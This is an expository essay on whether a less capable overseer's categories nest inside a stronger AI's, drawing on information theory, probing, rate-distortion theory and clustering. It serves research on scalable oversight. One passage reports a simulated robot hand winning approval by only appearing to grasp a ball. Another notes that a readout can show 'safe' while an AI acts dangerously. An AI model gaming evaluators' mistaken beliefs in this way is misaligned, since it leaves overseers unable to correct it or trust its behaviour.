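# Whether a Less Capable Overseer's Concepts Are Coarsenings of a Stronger AI's Concepts

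## What does it mean for one agent's concepts to be coarsenings of another's?

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually means that a person or a weaker model judges what the system does, and developers use those judgements to check or train it. The overseer makes these judgements in its own categories. Suppose a reviewer can sort computer programs only into "safe" and "unsafe", while the system she oversees sorts the same programs into several thousand kinds, according to how each handles memory, passwords, network connections and so on. If she would give the same label to all the programs within each kind, then her category "safe" is equivalent to a list of the system's kinds, and the conceptual part of overseeing the system is finding that list. If some kinds include both programs she would pass and programs she would reject, no list reproduces her category exactly.

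The overseer, whether human or model, is less capable than the AI in the sense that she can store and process less information about a situation. Her categories are coarsenings of the AI's when they are sums of the AI's categories. The two sets crosscut when neither agent's categories are sums of the other's.

Which relation holds between the overseer's concepts and the AI's matters for two research problems, ontology identification and weak-to-strong supervision. An agent's ontology is the set of categories and variables it uses to describe the world, and ontology identification is the task of finding what in an AI's ontology corresponds to a concept in the overseer's. A method that translates between the two needs a counterpart to the overseer's concept in the AI's ontology. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels. These labels follow the supervisor's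 categories, so it matters whether the stronger model can assemble those categories from its own.

### Partitions and refinements

A state is one of the situations that might arise. A partition divides the complete list of states into groups, called cells, so that every state belongs to exactly one cell. An agent's categories form a partition if the agent puts every state into exactly one category. Human categories are rarely this tidy, but the simple case is enough to define the terms, and degrees of membership and noise can be added later.

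Partition H is a coarsening of partition A, and A is a refinement of H, when every cell of H is a union of cells of A. For example, dividing a pack of playing cards by colour gives two cells, red and black, and dividing it by suit gives four. Red is hearts and diamonds together, and black is clubs and spades, so colour is a coarsening of suit. Dividing the pack into court cards and number cards crosscuts colour, because both groups contain red and black cards, and neither partition is a refinement of the other.

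*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines one partition as finer than another if the coarser partition groups together every pair of states that the finer one does. Mathematicians more often write the finer partition as the smaller of the two. Garrabrant writes it as the larger because he thinks of a partition as an ability to tell states apart, and of a finer partition as more of that ability. In some pairs of partitions, neither is finer, because each separates states that the other groups together.

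Any two partitions have a common refinement, the coarsest partition that keeps every distinction either of them makes. If one partition sorts cards by colour and the other by whether they are court cards, the common refinement has four cells: red court cards, black court cards, red number cards and black number cards. Someone who heard both agents' verdicts on every situation would know which cell of the common refinement each situation falls in. If the AI's partition refines the overseer's, the common refinement is just the AI's partition, so the overseer's verdict adds no information to the AI's.

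### Three equivalent tests

By definition, the overseer's concepts are a coarsening of the AI's if each overseer cell is a union of AI cells. An equivalent test is whether the overseer's category is a function of the AI's. If each overseer cell is a union of AI cells, then every AI cell lies inside a single overseer cell, so a look-up table can assign each AI category to one overseer category. Conversely, given such a table, the union of all the AI cells marked "safe" is the overseer's "safe" cell.

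The third test uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The entropy of a category, in bits, is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has 0. If a category's values have probabilities p, its entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the values, so three equally likely values give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one learns something else. H(overseer | AI) is the average uncertainty about the overseer's category once the AI's category is known. It equals the entropy of her verdict within each AI cell, multiplied by the cell's probability and summed over all the cells. H(overseer | AI) is zero if her category is a function of the AI's, and positive if an AI cell with nonzero probability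 contains cases on both sides of her line.

Unlike the tests using unions and look-up tables, the entropy test depends on how probable the states are. A state with probability zero adds nothing to H(overseer | AI), even if it sits in the wrong cell. The three tests agree when every state on the list has some chance of occurring. If an evaluator measures the entropy on a sample that leaves out some situations, a result of zero shows that the categories nest on the sample, but they may still crosscut on situations that turn up later.

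### Six states, worked through

Suppose there are six equally likely states, numbered 1 to 6. The overseer has two categories, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. Her verdict has an entropy of 1 bit.

Suppose the AI sorts the states into {1}, {2,3}, {4} and {5,6}. The overseer's first category combines {1} and {2,3}, and her second combines {4} and {5,6}. Each AI category falls within one of hers, so H(overseer | AI) is zero. H(AI | overseer) measures the extra detail in the AI's categories and is about 0.92 bit. If the overseer knows only that the state is in {1,2,3}, the chance of {1} is one-third and the chance of {2,3} is two-thirds, which gives an entropy of about 0.92 bit. The same calculation applies to {4,5,6}.

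If the AI instead sorts the same states into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, the cell {3,4} contains one state from each of the overseer's categories. The state falls in that cell one time in three, and then her two categories are equally likely, so H(overseer | AI) is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 bit. H(AI | overseer) is again about 0.92 bit, because given {1,2,3}, the AI's category is {1,2} with probability two-thirds and {3,4} with probability one-third. H(AI | overseer) measures how much detail the AI adds within the overseer's categories, but it is the same in the nesting and crosscutting cases, so it does not settle whether the AI's categories fit inside hers. If every state has nonzero probability, two partitions crosscut exactly when both conditional entropies are positive.

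A more concrete measure of the mismatch is the best-union error, the probability of misclassifying a situation when one replaces an overseer category with the closest union of AI cells. That union includes each AI cell that has more of its probability inside the category than outside it, and the error is the total probability of the parts that end up on the wrong side. For {1,2,3}, the union includes {1,2} and excludes {5,6}. The cell {3,4} is evenly split, so the error is 1/6 whether one includes it and misclassifies state 4 or excludes it and misclassifies state 3. A cautious translator could instead answer "certainly in the overseer's category" for {1,2}, "certainly outside it" for {5,6} and "cannot tell" for {3,4}. The translator would then never be wrong, but would give no answer a third of the time.

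The crosscutting AI has three cells and the overseer two, but having more categories does not make the AI's partition a refinement of the overseer's. Suppose the AI separates every state except 3 from 4, which gives it five of a possible six categories, {1}, {2}, {3,4}, {5} and {6}. H(overseer | AI) is still 1/3 bit and the best-union error is still 1/6, because the overseer doesn't need any of the new distinctions.

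The mismatch is much worse if the AI's cells are {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}. Each cell contains one state from each side of her line, so knowing the AI's category gives no information about hers. H(overseer | AI) is the full 1 bit, and the best-union error is 1/2, no better than a coin toss. Garrabrant calls such a pair of partitions a factorization of the six states, meaning that any choice of one cell from each partition picks out exactly one state, as a row and a column pick out one square of a grid.

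| AI partition | Number of cells | H(overseer \| AI) | H(AI \| overseer) | Best-union error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2,3}, {4}, {5,6} | 4 | 0 | 0.92 bit | 0 |
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 3 | 0.33 bit | 0.92 bit | 1/6 |
| {1}, {2}, {3,4}, {5}, {6} | 5 | 0.33 bit | 1.58 bits | 1/6 |
| {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6} | 3 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1/2 |

### Boundary mismatch and missing distinction

The AI with cells {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} fails the overseer in a different way from the AI with cells {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}. If the numbers stand for some quantity, such as age or temperature, the first AI tracks the same quantity as the overseer but divides it at different points. This is a boundary mismatch. For example, suppose a railway has separate fares for passengers under 5, from 5 to 15, and 16 or over, while a museum admits children under 12 free. The museum can't work out who enters free from the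 railway's fare bands, because the middle band includes ages on both sides of its limit. Splitting that band at 12 would be an easy fix, and if the railway's records include dates of birth, they already contain the information needed.

A missing distinction is a form of crosscutting in which the AI's categories carry little or no information about something the overseer tracks. For example, a parcel depot might classify parcels precisely by weight, size and destination, while a clerk wants to know which ones are fragile. If fragility is unrelated to those three properties, weighing parcels to the gram instead of the kilogram won't help her, and the depot would have to record some other property to identify the fragile parcels.

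Real cases often fall between the two. English speakers distinguish chairs, which seat one person, from sofas, which seat several, while Chinese speakers distinguish hard seats (*yizi*) from padded ones (*safa*), regardless of how many people they seat. Knowing that a seat is padded is some evidence that it is a sofa, since most sofas are padded, but it could also be a padded armchair. The label "missing distinction" fits such a case to the degree that the AI's categories don't settle the overseer's question.

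The best-union error can hide a missing distinction when the category is rare. Suppose one parcel in a hundred is fragile and the depot's files contain no information about which. The closest union of the depot's categories to "fragile" is the empty one, which calls nothing fragile, and its error is only 1 per cent. H(overseer | AI) is also small, about 0.08 bit, but that is the entire entropy of "fragile or not", so the files have lost all of it. In the six-state example, the boundary mismatch lost a third of the overseer's 1 bit. Dividing H(overseer | AI) by the entropy of the overseer's category gives the share lost, which is a better guide than the raw error rate for an overseer who watches for rare disasters.

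### Graded concepts

Judgements also come in degrees and with noise. A reviewer may be 70 per cent sure that a program is safe, and may pass on Tuesday what she rejected on Monday. Garbling extends coarsening to such cases. In QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one signal is a garbling of another if someone who sees the other could generate the first by passing what she sees through a random transformation. The transformation is a table that lists, for each value of the original signal, the probability of each value of the new one. Green and Stokey (1978) give a numerical example in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*. A signal takes its first value with probability 0.6 in one state of the world and 0.3 in another. A garbled copy takes its first value with probability 0.2 when the original takes its first value, and 0.9 when the original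 takes its second. The copy therefore takes its first value with probability 0.48 in the one state and 0.69 in the other. The gap between the states, which makes the signal useful, shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when the other serves every decision-maker at least as well, whatever she stands to gain or lose. This ranking of signals is called Blackwell's order. Coarsening is the case without noise, in which every probability in the table is 0 or 1.

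Green and Stokey show that garbling is a weaker relation than coarsening. A partition that refines another is at least as informative about any question, but a partition can be at least as informative as another without refining it. The reviewer might sort programs partly by how neatly the comments are laid out. Her categories would then crosscut those of an AI that ignores layout, although the AI's might still be more informative about safety. Green and Stokey also prove that any garbling can be represented as a coarsening if the list of states is enlarged to include how the noise turned out. Each state in the enlarged list records both agents' signals, and the less informed agent's cells group these pairs by her own signal alone. For oversight, this construction assumes a lot, because it treats the better-informed agent as if it could see the other's random errors. Without that assumption,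 garbling lets an AI imitate the overall pattern of a reviewer's verdicts but not reproduce her verdict on a particular program.

Blackwell's order also depends on how finely one describes what the signals are about. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) proves that one signal can beat another on a coarse question but fail to beat it on the finer question underneath, even when the losing signal carries no information beyond the coarse answer. Suppose half of all defective programs crash and the other half leak data. The AI flags every program that crashes and none that leak. The reviewer flags 40 per cent of defective programs, regardless of the type of defect, and neither ever flags a sound program. On the coarse question, "defective or not", the AI is strictly better, because it catches half the defects and could match the reviewer's record by dropping one in five of its flags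 at random. But the AI's flags don't distinguish leaking programs from sound ones, whereas the reviewer catches some of the leaks. An evaluation that scored both on "defective or not" would rank the AI above the reviewer and miss her advantage on leaks.

### Models that assume nesting

In some formal models of agents with different concepts, the concepts are nested by construction. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes how a smaller world arises from a larger one, using "world" to mean whatever a person is uncertain about. If she wonders which of a dozen eggs are rotten, her world has 2¹² = 4,096 states. If she cares only about the one brown egg among them, it has two. "The brown egg is rotten" fully describes one state of the smaller world and corresponds to 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger. Savage stresses that the smaller world comes from neglecting distinctions between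 states, not from leaving states out, so it is a coarsening of the larger one.

Economists have a more elaborate version for agents who are unaware of something. An agent is unaware of a possible lawsuit if she does not know of it and does not know that she does not know. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) introduced a model of unawareness among several people at once. The model has many state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. A projection maps each state of a richer space to the one state of a poorer space that describes it in fewer terms. Each state of the poorer space therefore stands for a set of states of the richer one, as with Savage's eggs. A less aware agent reasons in a poorer space.

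In this model, a poorer space is nested in a richer one, but two agents can be in spaces neither of which contains the other. *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2003) gives an example. The owner of a firm worth 100 is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce its value by 10, but unaware of a possible innovation that would add 10. A potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. At a price of 100, the buyer sees only a chance of gain in buying the firm and the owner sees only a chance of loss in keeping it, so both strictly prefer to trade. Each person's categories lack a distinction that the other's include, so neither set is a coarsening of the other. Both are coarsenings of a third space that includes the lawsuit and the innovation, but only someone describing the situation from outside reasons in that space at the time of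 the sale. Modeling an AI as the agent with the richest space and its overseer as an agent with a poorer one therefore assumes that the AI makes every distinction the overseer makes.

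## Is every overseer concept trivially a union of a strong AI's categories?

One could argue that any strong AI automatically makes every distinction its overseer makes. Suppose the AI's internal state differs between any two different situations. Its partition then puts each situation in its own cell, so it refines every other partition. In the six-state example, the AI's cells would be {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} and {6}, and any category the overseer could draw would be a union of them. For the categories she actually uses to be unions of the AI's cells, the AI's state only needs to differ between situations that she would label differently.

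Language models seem to meet this condition for the text they read. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost always leave a transformer, the neural network behind most language models, in different states. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing in. For any two prompts, some setting of the weights separates them, so the distance isn't zero everywhere, and ordinary training never moves the weights into the set where it is zero. The paper also reports billions of comparisons between prompts in six models, none of which found two prompts with the same state.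 The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could still make two states coincide. It also covers only differences that appear in the prompt. If a reviewer rejects a program because of a phone call that the AI has no record of, the AI's state doesn't determine her verdict.

The same conclusion follows if the AI can predict what the overseer would say. If its predictions are always right, grouping situations by prediction gives exactly the overseer's categories. If they are right 95 per cent of the time, the best-union error is at most 5 per cent. This version of the argument needs no assumption about how detailed the AI's state is, and it gets stronger as AIs get better at predicting people.

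But the argument from detailed states also works for things that understand nothing. Different programs have different text files, so if the code settles whether a program is safe, "safe" is a union of text files too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about BERT, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Processing a signal can't add information about anything else, so BERT's output can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence gives a different output, one can in principle recover the sentence from the output, so the output can't contain less information either. BERT's output therefore contains the information needed to tell nouns from verbs, but this is a fact about sentences and would hold for an untrained network as well.

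"The overseer's concepts are coarsenings of the AI's" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that some function, however complicated, maps the AI's states to the overseer's categories. A stronger claim is that a simple function does this and can be learned from a few labelled examples. The strongest is that such a function exists over the variables the AI uses to predict events and choose actions, and that it keeps working in new situations. The triviality argument establishes only the weakest claim, because the function could be a look-up table with a separate entry for every state the AI could be in.

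### Parity

Suppose the AI's state is a string of 20 bits, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the overseer's category is "an odd number of ones". The string determines the category, so H(overseer | AI) is zero, and the category is a union of 524,288 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. But no single bit provides any information about the category. For example, half the strings that begin with 1 have an odd number of ones, and so do half of those that begin with 0. Even 19 of the bits together provide no information about it, because the category still depends on the remaining bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

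A linear readout multiplies each bit by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "odd" or "even" depending on whether the total passes a threshold. The best one outputs "odd" for strings with nine ones or fewer and "even" for the rest, and is right for only 58.8 per cent of strings. Yet parity is easy to compute by reading along the string and flipping a switch at every 1.

How easy a function is to learn also depends on the learner. Suppose the category is the parity of some unknown subset of the 20 bits, which leaves about a million candidates. Each random labelled example has an even chance of eliminating any given wrong candidate, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong one survives is below one in a thousand. A learner who knows that the answer is a parity can find the subset by solving a set of linear equations. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities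 with Neural Networks*, proved that a common training method, gradient descent, does far worse when it is run with random noise on networks with one hidden layer. A small network of this kind can represent the parity exactly, but the number of training steps needed to make real progress grows exponentially with the size of the subset. Parities are difficult partly because, as *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, a guess at the subset shows no correlation with the labels unless it is exactly right, so a learner with nine of ten bits correct gets no sign that she is close.

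### Usable information

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, is H(overseer) − H(overseer | AI). It is a full 1 bit in the parity example, whether or not anyone can extract the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. One first chooses a family V of prediction rules, each of which looks at the AI's state and assigns a probability to each overseer category. If a rule assigns probability p to the category that turns out to be correct, its penalty is log₂(1/p) bits. A confident right answer costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. H_V(overseer | AI) is the lowest average penalty that rules in V can achieve, and H_V(overseer) is the lowest they can achieve without looking at the AI's state. The usable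 information is the difference:

I_V(AI → overseer) = H_V(overseer) − H_V(overseer | AI)

Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible rule, but it can be much less if V is smaller. In logistic regression, the log-odds of "odd" are a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits. If V contains only rules of this form, the best one for the 20-bit parity gives every bit a weight of zero and always answers "50 per cent", so the usable information is 0. A rule that gives the threshold answer with 58.8 per cent confidence extracts about 0.02 bit, and a rule that flips a switch at every 1 extracts the whole bit.

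Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a system processes data it already has. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages contain information about an opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the code can't use it until someone decrypts them. Similarly, if the AI computes the parity of its 20 bits and stores the answer as a 21st, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the information usable by logistic regression rises from 0 to 1 bit. Whether a simple readout can recover the overseer's concept therefore depends on what the AI has computed, which the triviality argument leaves out.

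The result also depends on the choice of V, and researchers disagree about whether to restrict it. Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the most accurate readout available, because a weaker one only gives a worse estimate of the information present. But their own experiments show why it matters how hard information is to extract. In theory, BERT's output contains at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a fixed list of numbers for that word, since the output also identifies the word. Yet in six of the eleven languages they tested, their readouts did slightly worse with BERT's output. They attributed this to limited training data and urged researchers to find a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that depends on how much data the learner has. For oversight, a reasonable choice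 of V is the set of rules that someone could fit reliably with the number of labels the overseer has time to give.

### Variables that the AI uses

A simple readout may find information that plays no part in what the AI does. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear readout of a model's final layer recovered the right answer on 74 per cent of the trials where the model had answered wrongly. A readout can also miss information that the AI uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that changing certain parts of image models' internal states altered their counts of objects, although readouts found little information about the count in those parts.

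Researchers can test whether an AI uses a variable by changing the variable and seeing what happens to the output. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, replace part of its state with the same part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, the next word after "Ann and Ben were in the shop, and Ben gave a book to" should be "Ann". A simple algorithm would record whether the first or second name is repeated, then output the other name. If the network works this way, replacing its record with the one from a sentence that repeats the first name should change its answer to "Ben".

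Even this test becomes trivial if any function of the state, however contorted, may count as the "record". In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. In experiments, they found perfect matches between the algorithm for names and language models with random weights, which can't do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

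The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the match from limited data or that it will hold for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a match on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. This is why the strongest claim has to include new situations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If her concept of sameness is general, she should still be able to do this when arrows replace the faces. If she can't, her concept at best covers some narrower range. Similarly, if a variable in the AI fits the reviewer's "safe" on every program she has labelled but not on the next batch, it is not her concept.

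### Verdicts and intended concepts

"The overseer's category" could refer either to the verdicts she gives, mistakes included, or to the concept she is trying to apply. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish the features that an AI's behaviour really has from those the human believes it has. In one experiment they describe, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they thought it was grasping the ball and gave positive feedback. They intended to reward grasping, but their verdicts rewarded looking like grasping from the camera's position. Better video would have helped them, but a person can read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

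Suppose that in the six-state example the overseer means {1,2,3} by "safe" but always mistakes state 4 for a safe one. Her verdicts divide the states into {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}. If the AI's only relevant variable is a perfect prediction of her verdict, the AI reproduces every verdict but misclassifies state 4 by her own standard. The best-union error for the intended concept is 1/6, and about 0.54 of its 1 bit of entropy remains once the AI's variable is known. The argument from prediction therefore recovers the overseer's verdicts, including her mistakes, but not the concept she intended.

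An AI with the cells {1}, {2,3}, {4} and {5,6} can express both the concept the overseer intends, which is the union of {1} and {2,3}, and the one she applies, which also includes {4}. But if developers choose the union that best fits her labels, they will choose the one that includes {4}, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't help. If they leave out state 4 because she finds it hard to judge, the two unions fit the remaining labels equally well. In research on ontology identification, a "human simulator" is a system that reports what the human would believe, and a "direct translator" is one that reports what the AI itself has found. Lang and Forré propose modeling what the human believed when she gave her feedback. If developers know that an evaluator thought a robot hand was holding a ball, they can treat her approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for what the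 hand actually did. To do this, they need a good model of her beliefs in addition to her labels.

Oversight requires the strongest claim to hold for the concept the overseer intends. The existence of a function doesn't help her, because she can't label every state. A simple readout learned from a few examples may be enough to sort familiar cases. But if the AI chooses its actions using other variables, the readout can still show "safe" when the AI starts doing something dangerous, and correcting what the readout measures won't correct the AI's behaviour. She most needs a translation in cases that are new or too hard for her to judge, where she can't check the readout against her own verdict.

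## Do the best coarse categories nest inside the best finer ones?

Suppose an overseer and an AI have the same purpose, but the AI can use more categories. If each chooses the best categories its capacity allows, the AI often does better by putting all its boundaries in different places from the overseer's than by keeping the overseer's boundaries and adding more.

### A number between 0 and 1

Suppose a situation is a number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent divides the interval into cells, remembers only which cell the number fell in, and later guesses the number. Its error is the average squared difference between the guess and the number. The best guess is the midpoint of the cell, and with that guess a cell of length L adds L³/12 to the error. The error is lowest when all the cells have the same length, so the lowest error with k cells is 1/(12k²).

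An overseer with two cells should therefore divide the interval at 1/2, for a loss of 1/48. An AI with three cells should divide it at 1/3 and 2/3, for a loss of 1/108. These partitions crosscut, because half of the AI's middle cell lies on each side of the overseer's boundary. The best-union error is 1/6 and H(overseer | AI) is 1/3 bit. Both values match the six-state example with the cells {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, because that example is this one with the interval cut into sixths.

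Either agent could make the partitions nest by accepting a larger error. If the AI has to keep a boundary at 1/2, its best three-cell partition leaves one half whole and cuts the other in two. Its error is then 1/96 + 1/384 = 5/384, about 41 per cent more than its minimum of 1/108. If instead the overseer has to build her two categories from the AI's thirds, she must merge two of them, and her error rises by 33 per cent, from 1/48 to 1/36. They do much better by planning together. With a shared boundary at about 0.41 and a second one for the AI at about 0.71, each agent's error is only about 9 per cent above its minimum.

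The mismatch shrinks as the AI gets more cells. If k is even, one of the AI's boundaries falls exactly on 1/2 and the partitions nest. If k is odd, the middle cell has length 1/k and straddles the overseer's boundary, so the best-union error is 1/(2k), which is already below half a per cent with 101 cells. The increase in the AI's own error from forcing the partitions to nest falls even faster. With 101 cells, keeping a boundary at 1/2 would raise that error only about 0.03 per cent above its minimum.

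Even numbers of cells nest here only because the number is equally likely to fall anywhere. *Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) considers a number with a standard normal distribution. The best two cells are "negative" and "positive", and the best four divide each of these in two. But the best eight do not refine the best four, because the best four have boundaries at 0 and about ±0.98, and the best eight have boundaries at 0 and about ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. If an overseer with four categories asks whether the number is above 0.98, no union of the AI's eight cells matches that category exactly, since one cell runs from 0.50 to 1.05. The best-union error is about 1.6 per cent.

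An AI can have many categories and still divide each quantity coarsely. If a situation consists of ten independent numbers and the AI cuts each into thirds, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells, or about 16 bits of capacity. Yet if an overseer only wants to know whether the first number is below 1/2, the best-union error is still 1/6. Cutting each number into 101 parts would bring the error below half a per cent for all ten, but would take about 67 bits.

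### Successive refinement

Engineers met the same problem in data compression. Someone who sends a rough version of a picture may later want to sharpen it without wasting any of the data already sent. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect descriptions, provides a way to measure how well this can work. The rate is the number of bits used per item, and the distortion is the average error. R(D) is the lowest rate at which a sender who describes long blocks of items together can keep the distortion at or below D. It equals the smallest mutual information between an item X and its reconstruction for which the average distortion is at most D.

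Suppose the sender first sends R(D₁) bits per item to reach distortion D₁, then sends another R(D₂) − R(D₁) bits per item to reach a lower distortion D₂. In total she uses R(D₂) bits per item, the same as if she had aimed for D₂ from the start. Equitz and Cover call this successive refinement, and call a source successively refinable if this is possible for every pair of distortions.

Equitz and Cover proved that successive refinement from D₁ to D₂ is possible exactly when some optimal coarse reconstruction X₁ and some optimal fine one X₂ form a Markov chain X → X₂ → X₁, where X is the item being described. The coarse reconstruction is then a garbling of the fine one, so anyone who knows the fine one learns nothing more about the item from the coarse one.

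A normal variable with squared error satisfies the condition. If its variance is 1, then R(D) = ½ log₂(1/D), so 1 bit per item reduces the distortion to 1/4 and 2 bits reduce it to 1/16. The chain starts with a coarse reconstruction drawn from a normal distribution with variance 3/4. Adding independent normal noise with variance 3/16 gives the fine reconstruction, and adding further independent normal noise with variance 1/16 gives the item. The variances sum to 1, each reconstruction is optimal for its rate, and the coarse reconstruction and the item are independent given the fine one. Equitz and Cover also proved that any source with finitely many values is refinable if the distortion is the probability of a wrong reconstruction.

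The best four and eight cells for a single normally distributed number don't nest, but the best descriptions of long blocks of such numbers can. For a single number, there is one best way to divide the line into eight cells, and its boundaries may not include those of the best four. For a long block, a great many codes perform almost equally well because only the average error over the block matters, so the sender can pick a fine code that suits the coarse one. In the proof, the sender randomly draws a list of coarse reconstructions of the whole block, then draws a separate list of finer ones around each. The Markov condition guarantees that the finer ones have the right distribution overall.

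This arrangement also makes the code easier to search. With blocks of 20 numbers and 1 bit per number at each stage, she compares each block with about a million coarse reconstructions and then with about a million finer ones. Without the tree, she would compare it with about a trillion.

The results for blocks have limited relevance to concepts, because a reviewer decides whether a single program is safe. A block code describes perhaps a thousand programs at once, and its description of each one depends on the other 999. The results fit best when a single situation has many similar, independent parts, which an agent could describe together. For an overseer who sorts situations into a few categories one at a time, the interval is the better guide.

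### A stronger agent without a weaker one's distinction

Even with long blocks, some sources are not refinable. Equitz and Cover give a counterexample with three possible values, 1, 2 and 3. The value 2 has a small probability p, the other two are equally likely, and the distortion is the distance between the reconstruction and the true value. At very low rates, the best description sometimes uses 2 as the reconstruction, because 2 is never more than one step from the true value. At somewhat higher rates, it uses only 1 and 3. Either one leaves the probability that the true value is 2 at exactly p, so the finer description contains no information about whether the value is 2. The coarse description contains a little of this information, so it cannot be produced by garbling the finer one.

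With p = 0.1, for example, one optimal coarse description uses about 0.017 bit per item. Its answer either raises the probability of the middle value to 11 per cent or lowers it to 9 per cent. An optimal description that uses about 0.31 bit leaves that probability at 10 per cent. So an agent with eighteen times the capacity and the same purpose lacks a distinction that the weaker agent faintly makes. The answer "2" becomes useful again above about 0.79 bit, and a complete description, which takes about 1.37 bits, separates all three values.

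This missing distinction comes from capacity alone. It is small and temporary, but it shows that an agent's distinctions need not accumulate as its capacity grows. Chow and Berger (1997), in *Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures*, reported another failure, for sources whose distributions combine several bell curves symmetrically.

### The cost of making categories nest

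For squared error, nesting never adds many bits per item. Lastras and Berger (2001), in *All sources are nearly successively refinable*, proved that for any source of independent items and any two levels of distortion, some two-stage description exceeds the minimum rate by at most half a bit per item at each stage. If the first stage must be optimal, the second needs at most 1 bit per item more than the minimum. For a normal source, an extra half bit per item halves the squared error, and an extra whole bit quarters it.

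The version with an optimal first stage applies when the overseer's description is fixed and the AI has to build on it. An AI that uses 20 bits per item could then include the overseer's full description and still do at least as well as an unconstrained AI with 19 bits, which is a small loss. If the overseer has to adapt instead, losing even half a bit is a lot for an overseer with only 1 bit.

If an AI's designers never considered the overseer's categories, there is no reason to expect the AI's finer categories to fit inside them. *Stealing Bits From a Quantized Source* (Cohen, Draper and colleagues, 2006) studies this unplanned case, where a fine description has to be shortened but wasn't designed to be. It finds that for squared error and a very wide class of sources, the gap between this and planned refinement is at most half a bit when the descriptions are fine enough. An overseer could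 therefore build a fairly good coarse description from the AI's, but its boundaries would differ from her own. In the interval example, she can merge two of the thirds to get a usable pair of categories, but she can't recover "below 1/2".

Research on clustering gives a similar guarantee for finite sets of data, without relying on long blocks. A clustering algorithm divides data points into groups so that the points in each group are close together. A hierarchical clustering begins with every point in its own group and merges groups until one is left, so its coarser groups are unions of its finer ones. Dasgupta and Long (2010), in *Performance guarantees for hierarchical clustering*, start with six evenly spaced points on a line. The best two groups and the best three crosscut as in the six-state example, so no hierarchy contains both. They then ask how much worse than the best grouping a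 hierarchy must be at some level.

Dasgupta and Long judge a grouping by the largest radius among its groups, where smaller is better. They proved that every set of data has a hierarchy whose largest radius is at most eight times the minimum for every number of groups at once. Their method picks any point, then the point farthest from it, then the point farthest from both, and so on. For any k, using the first k points as centres gives k groups whose largest radius is at most twice the minimum, but the groups for different values of k don't nest. To make them nest, the method builds a tree by connecting each later point to the nearest point at a coarser scale. Cutting the tree at k − 1 connections gives k groups, and each further cut divides one of them. Some popular methods that merge the closest groups step by step also produce hierarchies, but they have no such guarantee. With one of them,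 single linkage, the largest radius can be a factor of k worse than that of the best k groups.

Arutyunova and Röglin (2022), in *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering*, found the smallest factor that works for all data. It is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, and falls to 4 if the centre of each group has to be one of its own points. Both values come from worst cases built to be hard. For the six points on a line, a hierarchy that keeps the best three groups has a cost 1.5 times the minimum at two groups. For average squared distance, which is closer to the cost in the interval example, Plaxton proved that some constant factor is enough. Arutyunova and Röglin describe a later general method whose constant is 576, even when it starts from the best grouping at each level, so we can infer little from this guarantee about the cost on ordinary data.

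All these bounds concern hierarchies that are built deliberately. They show that an AI could include the overseer's categories, or something close to them, with little loss of accuracy, but not that an AI that simply minimises its own error will do so. In the interval example with 101 cells, keeping the overseer's boundary raises the error by only 0.03 per cent, but an exact optimiser would still not keep it. A designer who wanted the AI to keep that boundary could require it with almost no loss of accuracy.

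### The information bottleneck

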